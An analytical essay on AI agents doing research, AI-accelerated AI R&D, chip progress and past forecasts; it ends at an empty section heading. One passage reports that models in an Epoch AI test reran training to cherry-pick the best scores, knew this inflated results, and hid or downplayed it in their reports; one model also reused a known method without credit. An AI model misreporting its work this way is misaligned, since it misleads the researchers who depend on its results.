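Tests with a score can't measure how well agents do research that has no score. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. A few papers were accepted, but reviewers are inconsistent and a developer can choose not to report rejections. If a poor paper has a 20 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits five has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

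Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it learned from. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and internet access. The original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

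They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started well, reviewing the literature, repairing broken software and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' initial ones, but they dismissed these after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and spent most of the remaining time arguing that no good detector existed. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

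More time would probably not have fixed either paper. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use, despite being encouraged to spend the rest. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents never accepted their own drafts in fifteen rounds of self-review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

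To check whether the first model or its software was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the first by finding a real dataset to work with, but its experiments were also too small and produced nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

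Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also worked on the questions for months, while the agents had six days. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and say that some members of their team are known for doubting runaway self-improvement. But the agents also did better than most of the team predicted. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and the agents resolved all but one of the technical obstacles. The test is good evidence that these models could do the engineering in a research project but could not manage the project.

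### Rediscovering a method that worked

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of research that has a score, but where raising the score takes a new idea. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time, without internet access, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The aim was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That method was published too recently for the first two models in the test to have seen it.

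On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol could see. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, according to Owen and Bye.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look better than it is. If chance moves a score by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Records of the models' reasoning show that both recognised this. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them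 out.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its report, and the human method was probably in both models' training data. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of that method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after poor results in several experiments. Epoch AI also ran an experiment in which it gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of the three matched the original score, which suggests that the models had trouble making an idea work as well as coming up with one.

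Epoch AI gave no human researchers the same task, which is a large gap in the test. Most research ideas fail, but Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded, so a skilled person with 3,000 processor hours might also have found nothing comparable. The failure of models that already had the method is therefore stronger evidence than the failure of models to invent it.

The false reporting also reduces the value of the work, since a person has to check every result. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents reported failures honestly, and the main agent caught five errors or false reports by its assistants. The main agent had been told to double-check, which may explain some of the difference. According to *How AI could slow scientific progress*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that AI could slow science by encouraging too many papers and careless software. A commenter there objects that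 this argument applies only to that year's models. The misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's test show that results still needed checking as of October 2026.

### Choosing questions and judging answers

A researcher also has to decide what is worth knowing. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that struggling with old conjectures leads mathematicians to new ones and gives them a sense of which problems and methods are promising. If machines settle large numbers of conjectures, people may lose the work that taught them to pose good ones.

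OpenAI's staff report something similar about their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes that some of the rise may come from researchers handing over more suitable tasks. According to the same article, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still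 credited people with all of their ideas. Some said that the agents lacked "research taste", but another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

Credit for ideas is partly a matter of opinion, and researchers may overrate their own share. A case in physics shows more exactly what a person contributed. Physicists make some theories precise by replacing continuous space with a grid of points. For about fifty years they have had trouble doing this for the weak nuclear force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, chose this problem and proposed extending an approach that Martin Lüscher developed in 1998 for a simpler case. According to *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Craig revised the strategy several times with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and Astra then led the proof. Craig does not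 seem to have written about such grids before, which suggests that a person can now choose and pursue such a question without being a specialist in it.

Some mathematicians argue that even proving the Riemann hypothesis was only part of a mathematician's job. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", Tao said, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. In a lecture quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), Tao urged mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University similarly complained that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?". But James Maynard thought that it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it properly, according to The Algorithmic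 Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

This fairly describes what the first version lacked, but it is weak evidence that people will remain better at supplying it. AI systems have already helped shorten the proof and are helping draft a guide for human readers. Understanding also wasn't part of the challenge when the problem was open. If a person had published an ugly but correct proof in 2025, mathematicians would have complained about the style but still regarded the hypothesis as proved.

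The argument that people will keep choosing research questions mixes two separate reasons. People may be better than machines at judging which questions will prove fruitful, but the agents that matched experts' first hypotheses have weakened this claim. People may also choose the questions because they pay for research and want it to serve their purposes. A patients' charity will go on deciding which disease to study however good machines become, but this doesn't make its staff better scientists than the machines.

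The evidence is mixed in fields where experts judge quality by reading. One academic asked Fable to write a paper applying their past ten years of work on risk to advanced AI models. Future of Being Human's *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing* calls the result an original contribution and almost good enough to submit. Getting the paper to that point took nearly two days of detailed feedback and checking of claims and citations. On an earlier task, a single request had produced a paper that seemed impressive but was shallow. The academic may have been generous, since the new paper was based on their own ideas. Still, two days is very little for a paper they had been meaning to write for some time.

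### Experiments and trials

Some delays don't depend on how clever the researcher is. On 9 September 2026, the company Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the large final test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Better thinking can shorten some trials. Suppose 20 percent of patients with a disease relapse within a year, and a drug lowers the figure to 15 percent. A trial needs about 900 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. If a machine could pick out patients at twice the risk, and the drug lowered their relapses from 40 to 30 percent, about 350 in each group would be enough. A company could recruit them sooner, but it would still have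 to wait a year to count the relapses. It might avoid part of that wait by measuring a blood marker that predicts relapse, but somebody would first have to show in patients that the prediction holds.

Autonomous laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, remove a different kind of delay. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to one. The model designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and used each round of results to plan the next. It cut the cost of the protein by about 40 percent. The reaction takes hours and an instrument measures how much protein it makes, so the model could get a score from the laboratory much as it would from a computer program.

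Laboratories like this can extend checkable research well beyond mathematics, to any field where experiments are quick, cheap and easy to measure. They help less when each experiment depends on the last and takes a long time. If cells need two weeks to grow, a robot can test thousands of cultures at once but can complete at most 26 rounds a year.

Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, often gives in minutes a shape that used to take months of laboratory work. But it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that experimenters had measured over decades. Computers can simulate without such data when scientists know the equations, as they do for processor design. Scientists don't have the equations for how a new drug affects a whole patient, and they have far less data on this than AlphaFold had on proteins.

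Defector arranges the sciences on a scale from deductive fields, where reasoning settles the question, to inductive ones, where only observation can. Machines have advanced furthest at the deductive end, in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science. Physics is likely to be harder because several theories may be consistent with everything physicists have observed, and then only a new measurement can decide between them. The article also mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity, but this is weak evidence that physics is harder, since OpenAI's agents used about 325 times as many on the Navier–Stokes problem.

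Waiting for results slows people and machines alike, but it still limits how fast a machine can learn to do research. A model can attempt a million proofs and find out at once which are right, but if only a few dozen trials of a certain kind finish each year, machines and people have the same few dozen results to learn from. This argument for a slow overtaking depends less than the others on the weaknesses of current models.

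### How long the gap might last

Test results go out of date within months. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, lists the evaluator METR's measurements of models' time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It rose from 40 minutes in 2024 to about six hours in 2025 and about 12 hours in early 2026. If it doubles every six months, it will reach about 480 working hours, or a three-month project, in less than three years. But METR's tasks have clear measures of success, so the trend may not apply to the kind of project on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed.

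Newer models have not closed the gap completely. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim the gap is permanent. AI as Normal Technology accepts that better training or agent software might overcome the lack of judgment, and plans to repeat the test regularly to see how quickly that happens.

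When no test shows which idea is working, agents have been poor at noticing that their approach has failed and finding another. The broader claim that machines lack deep originality has become harder to defend, because Claude refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that computer scientists had failed to find for decades. The model had a reliable test for its ideas and could try a great many bad ones, but that doesn't make the algorithm less original.

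Developers could overcome this weakness by building a machine that judges research well and training other models on its verdicts, much as they now train them on proofs and code. Research without a mechanical test would then become partly checkable. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this approach because their AI reviewers kept rejecting bad drafts. But every draft was bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A better test would be whether the reviewer could tell strong unpublished papers from weak ones.

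## Whether machine researchers can speed up science and chips

Machines now do research in some fields, including AI, so progress in AI can speed up further progress. A better model helps researchers build the next one and may also help engineers design the chips used to train it. If that help is large enough, it could offset the slowdown in hardware.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, and the improved models run on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI helps design chips that do more computing for the same money or power. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips. The software loop can run fastest because it only requires training a new model,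 while the other two require manufacturing better chips or building new factories.

Any of these loops can stall if ideas get harder to find too quickly. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the research a company can do in a month, and the first doubling takes a year. If every further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next two take nine months and just under seven months. If every further doubling needs three times as much, the next two take 18 months and 27 months, so progress would slow down even if machines did all the work.

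### How much faster AI research has become

The closest outside study of the software loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

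The main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Doubling the pace means that Anthropic's models gained as many points in the past year as they used to gain in two. It doesn't mean that they became twice as capable. The size of the acceleration depends on the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
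| The same models, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

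The evidence for a doubling comes mainly from one company, and OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. Together these figures suggest an acceleration of about 17 percent, though the comparison is rough because the periods overlap.

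Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR took no payment and criticised the company, concluding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

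The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the pace of progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would then have raised it about 1.8-fold. But one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR believes that causes other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

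### What the companies count

The companies' own figures mostly measure how much work AI does. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, but their success rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Across broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

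By October each OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, 11 times as much as in May. The index shows nothing close to an elevenfold acceleration. Agents may spend much of that time on failed attempts, or on work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate records of the work, such as Slack messages. It found no area in which Claude worked at the highest level, at which AI chooses a problem, solves it and puts the solution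 into use without people.

If the tasks Claude led had previously taken 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, the same staff could finish all their work about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The speedup could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

### The slow part of the work

The same arithmetic that limits computers with many cores applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and machines do 80 days of the work ten times faster. The project now takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the machines did their share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is only five times faster. With the tenfold speedup, the 20 unchanged days make up 71 percent of the project, so most of the time that could still be saved is there.

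OpenAI similarly warned in September that tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Agents were still doing little high-level planning.

But this calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. When it is zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. The higher the elasticity, the less a shortage of one input matters.

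Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code output to estimate this elasticity. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. At an elasticity of zero, coding and other work must stay in fixed proportion, so even instantaneous coding could at most double the output of both, and an eightfold rise would be impossible. At an elasticity of 0.5, the rise would require AI to make coding 23 times faster while researchers spent only 17 percent of their time on it. Kwa thinks the true elasticity is probably at least 0.5.

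At an elasticity of one, a researcher's output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research. Elasticities between 0.5 and 2 give nearly the same answer. The weakest part of the argument is its use of the amount of code as a measure. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. After correcting for this and allowing for AI to speed up important code less than trivial code, Kwa gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

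### Researchers and computing power

Faster researchers still need chips to test their ideas. The table shows how much depends on the elasticity between research labour and computing power. It assumes that the two start out equally important and that the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed:

| Elasticity | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
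| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is 0.5, a company could at most double its pace of research, however many copies of its machine researchers it ran. If the elasticity is 2, a shortage of chips would barely slow the feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software.

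Nobody has measured well how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computing equally, the two were good substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which means each realistic experiment needs more computing power, the two became complements, and extra labour could do little without more chips. Data on four companies over ten years are too limited to settle which version is right. Researchers can learn some things from small models, but they have to confirm that an improvement still works at full size.

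Many forecasters use an elasticity of one as a compromise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests estimating the pace of research by multiplying labour to the power 0.55 by compute to the power 0.45. Doubling the pace without extra chips would then take about 3.5 times as much labour.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that METR's result implies an even larger gain. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so algorithmic progress must more than double its pace for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a factor of two to three. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra suggests about a tenfold increase in labour.

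In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them 12 times faster. METR gave the polls little weight because people had voted with emoji reactions. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff, but the trial shows that such impressions can be far from the truth.

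In a survey, 101 research staff at OpenAI said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If agents make up for losing 40 percent of the staff, they multiply the work of the remaining staff by about 1.7. With Greenblatt's formula, that speeds up research by about 32 percent, while the answer about computing power implies about 17 percent. The questions were hypothetical, but both answers fit OpenAI's modest acceleration better than they fit a tenfold gain in labour.

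METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips, data or ideas would stop Anthropic's progress within a year. But it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The software loop is probably already making AI research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. It is much less clear whether the loop can continue for years with the same chips.

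### What machines can do for chips

Machines are well suited to designing circuits because software can simulate a design and measure the result. OpenAI's models shrank one unit of the company's AI chip by about 13 percent, making that unit 1.15 times as dense. At TSMC's present rate, manufacturing improvements take about two years to increase density that much. But the gain applies only to that unit. If units like it filled a quarter of the chip, the whole chip would shrink by only about 3 percent. Designers also can't count on finding as much waste to remove the following year.

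Machines have a harder job in process development, where engineers look for the temperatures, gases and other settings that make a transistor reliably. Kanarik and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, tested people and algorithms in a virtual game where each player had to find working settings for a manufacturing step at the lowest cost. Experienced engineers did better in the early search, while algorithms were cheaper at the final tuning. Having engineers start the job and an algorithm finish it cost half as much as using engineers alone. Today's language models contain much more knowledge about chipmaking than those algorithms did, and might also take over the early search.

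In chip research, unlike in a game, machine researchers would have to wait for wafers. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory, so an experiment that needs finished chips can go through at most four rounds a year. Engineers can shorten many experiments by running only a few of the steps, and they can try different settings on different wafers at the same time. But they have to make a great many complete chips to find a fault that affects one transistor in a billion. A standard ageing test then runs the chips hot for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. When a factory is sold out, as TSMC's 3 nm lines were in 2026, every test wafer also replaces one that a customer would have bought.

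imec said in January 2026 that AI models were changing much faster than chips, which take years to design, validate and produce. It is setting up a team of a few dozen experts, imec.AI-labs, to work out what hardware future kinds of AI will need. This is research on chips for AI, not a plan to hand chip research over to AI. A second programme may offer machines more to do. imec wants to optimise logic, memory, power delivery and cooling together, because solving a problem in one can create a problem in another. Its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said this requires constant iteration between specialists. A machine could search through such combinations in simulation before anyone made a wafer.

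The chip-technology loop looks powerful if only the number of researchers matters. At the rate of decline that Bloom and colleagues found, each doubling of transistor counts took only about 15 percent more research than the one before. If every doubling also doubled the number of machine researchers, the next would take little more than half as long. But as the number of human researchers grew, so did their budgets for new tools, factories and test wafers. Machine researchers would have only the existing equipment, so the low elasticities in the table may be more accurate for chipmaking than for software.

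### How soon faster hardware could appear

imec's roadmap implies that transistor density will double about every seven years. To restore a two-year doubling, the whole process of developing and introducing nodes would have to run 3.5 times faster. Making 80 percent of it ten times faster would be just enough. If factories, tool deliveries and tests take up half of the time instead of a fifth, the same tenfold gain would shorten the doubling time only to just under four years. Half seems the more realistic share, given how long wafers take. Machine researchers could therefore plausibly make density grow almost twice as fast as imec expects, but a return to the historical pace would need much faster factories too.

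Faster research would also bring chips to their physical limits sooner. It might be most valuable for making an alternative such as reversible computing practical, because that could raise the limit on efficiency.

The chip-production loop makes more of the chips that already exist, so it doesn't require smaller transistors, but it has the longest delays. A new factory usually takes at least two years to build. A leading-edge one also needs EUV machines from ASML, the only company that makes them, and ASML and its suppliers would have to expand too. Robots could speed up construction, but until they have been manufactured in large numbers, AI is more likely to increase chip production by earning the money to pay for it than by building the factories.

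Machine researchers would affect software, chip design and transistor density at different times. Better software can reach users within months, but improvements to a chip's design have to wait for the next product, usually a year or more. Transistor density would respond last, because TSMC has already set out its nodes through 2029 and a new kind of transistor takes years to move from the laboratory to the factory. Even if machines begin to transform process research in 2027, the effect on density is unlikely to appear before the early 2030s. An early sign of faster progress would be stacked transistors going on sale well before 2036, the date Vandenameele now gives for them.

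## How past forecasts have fared

In 2026 imec delayed its target date for stacked transistors by three years, and the dates in its older roadmaps have slipped too. People who predicted the end of Moore's law were mostly too pessimistic and named a year that was too early. For decades, many forecasts of machine intelligence were too optimistic, but most of those from 2024 and 2025 were too cautious.

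### Predictions that Moore's law would end

Early warnings often concerned lithography, the printing of patterns with light. People announced the end of the optical method in 1977 and again in 1986, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, yet factories still print many layers of a chip that way. *limits of computing*, an article in the magazine Byte from about 1997, explains that light copies a pattern accurately only if its wavelength is no greater than the smallest detail, and puts the limit for ultraviolet lasers and optical tricks at about 100 nm. Chipmakers got well past that limit by distorting the mask and, later, by exposing the finest layers more than once. TSMC still printed those layers with 193 nm lasers in its first 7 nm process, in 2018.

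Many other people took the high cost of chip factories as a sign that serious technical barriers were close. Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law* looks back at an article from that time, when Intel was spending $1.1 billion on a factory in Oregon and $1.3 billion on one in Arizona. Leading factories now cost more than ten times as much, and companies still build them because chip sales have grown too.

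Gordon Moore remarked in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that by 1995 people were using his name for almost any industry trend that made a straight line on a logarithmic chart. He concluded that year that the trend was "not going to stop soon", according to the Computer History Museum. Intel's Pentium then had nearly 5 million transistors. Doubling every two years from the 2,300 in Intel's first processor in 1971 would have given 9.4 million, so the rule was off by only about a factor of two after 24 years.

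Two years later Moore expected density to reach atomic limits around 2017, according to the software company Spiria. But density has more than doubled since 2018, and gates in the N2 generation are still about 48 nm apart, or roughly 200 silicon atoms. In an interview that Physics World quotes, Moore admitted that he could never see more than a couple of generations ahead before some kind of wall, but said that "those walls keep receding". He still thought that the speed of light and the size of atoms would eventually stop the shrinking.

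The prediction of Robert Colwell, a director at DARPA, the US military's research agency, is harder to score. In August 2013 he told a chip conference that Moore's law could be called dead in 2020 at the earliest, though he might accept 2022. *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says* (Merritt, 2013) describes the law as fitting twice as many transistors into the same area every two years. TSMC's densest logic went from 108 million transistors per square millimetre in 2018 to about 138 million in 2020, a gain of 28 percent instead of the 100 percent the law requires. By that definition Colwell was right, though his date was perhaps a little late. But density has kept rising since, so anyone who expected it to stop at the 7 nm node was wrong.

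Intel's Mark Bohr joked that the end of Moore's law "is always 10 years away", according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. The joke is a fair criticism of people who expected a halt, but less fair to those who expected the two-year doubling to fail, since that pace did not last.

### Roadmaps that slipped

The companies that planned the next nodes expected them too soon. The 2015 international roadmap forecast that gates would be only 32 nm apart by 2021, and that shrinking would stop being worthwhile by then. Five years later, gates on TSMC's N3 chips are 45 nm apart, about 40 percent further than forecast. Manufacturers did more or less stop moving gates closer together, but at a wider spacing than planned.

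imec's dates have moved in the same direction. Its roadmaps of 2022 and 2023 put A2, the last node on the list, in 2036. The roadmap of 2026 puts it in about 2041. In 2022 A2 was 14 years away, and four years later it is 15 years away.

imec's older plan scheduled a new node every two years, starting with N2 in 2024. N2 arrived in 2025, A14 has moved from 2026 to 2028, and A3 has moved from 2034 to 2038. imec now allows about two and a half years for each node, which accounts for most of the five-year slip. If it has now judged the interval correctly, the dates should hold better than before, but it changed its mind about stacked transistors this year, which is a reason to doubt that they will.

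Planners do better when the date is near and the money is already committed. Ungerer, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) reported in *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* that the United States planned to have a supercomputer capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2021 or 2022. Frontier reached that speed in May 2022. They also expected ordinary silicon transistors to stop shrinking, which they called the "foreseeable end of CMOS scaling", and listed possible replacements such as carbon nanotubes and diamond, none of which has replaced silicon so far. They called the document a vision instead of a roadmap partly because timings so far ahead are hard to predict.

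Many sceptics expected progress to stop, and planners expected it to continue at the old pace, but it continued more slowly. A forecast in 2013 that density would double about every six years would have been more accurate than either.

### Old forecasts of machine intelligence

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true.

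Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Forecasters most often expected it 15 to 25 years later, no matter when they made the prediction. Experts disagreed widely, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed.

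This is good evidence that the people in the database had no reliable method, but weaker evidence that forecasters are too optimistic. Nobody had built a human-level machine by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was necessarily too early, and predictions that were too late could not yet be proven wrong. Predictions of the end of Moore's law have the same problem as long as density keeps rising.

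Some mathematicians underestimated computers. When the Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven prize problems in 2000, Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of this kind, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey.

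The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised people even more. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* mentions forecasters who until recently expected the problem to remain unsolved before 2035. Only a month before the proof, Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

### The Millennium Prize question

The best-documented forecast about machines and research comes from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes.

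*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's experts receive about $167 for each survey they complete and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. They spent a median of 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, so most gave the Millennium question less than ten minutes.

The table gives the experts' answers. For comparison, its last column shows the chance that at least one problem is solved by each date if solutions come at random, at the average rate since 2000 of one every 25 years.

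| Deadline | Bottom quartile of experts | Median expert | Top quartile of experts | One solution every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | – | 10% | – | 9% |
| End of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 46% |

The median answers for 2027 and 2030 are close to what would follow if problems were solved as rarely as before and AI was involved each time. Only the median for 2040 allows for much acceleration. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, the most confident tenth gave at least 95 percent, and the least confident tenth gave at most 10 percent.

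Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and expected to do so within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and about two months too early, though OpenAI published first. These experts also pointed out that mathematics has clear rules and that programs can check proofs. They expected improved language models to be enough if they could use such programs.

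Experts with low forecasts doubted that success in competitions meant much. A gifted pupil can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem. Models also solved fewer than 10 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Many of these experts thought that language models could only recombine known methods, and some expected that progress would require an entirely new design. They could cite the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems.

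Fifteen months later, the second group's argument about language models looked much worse. Its argument about the record since 2000 was reasonable, but a rate measured while only people worked on the problems was a poor guide to what would happen once machines could work on them too.

### The event and the official answer

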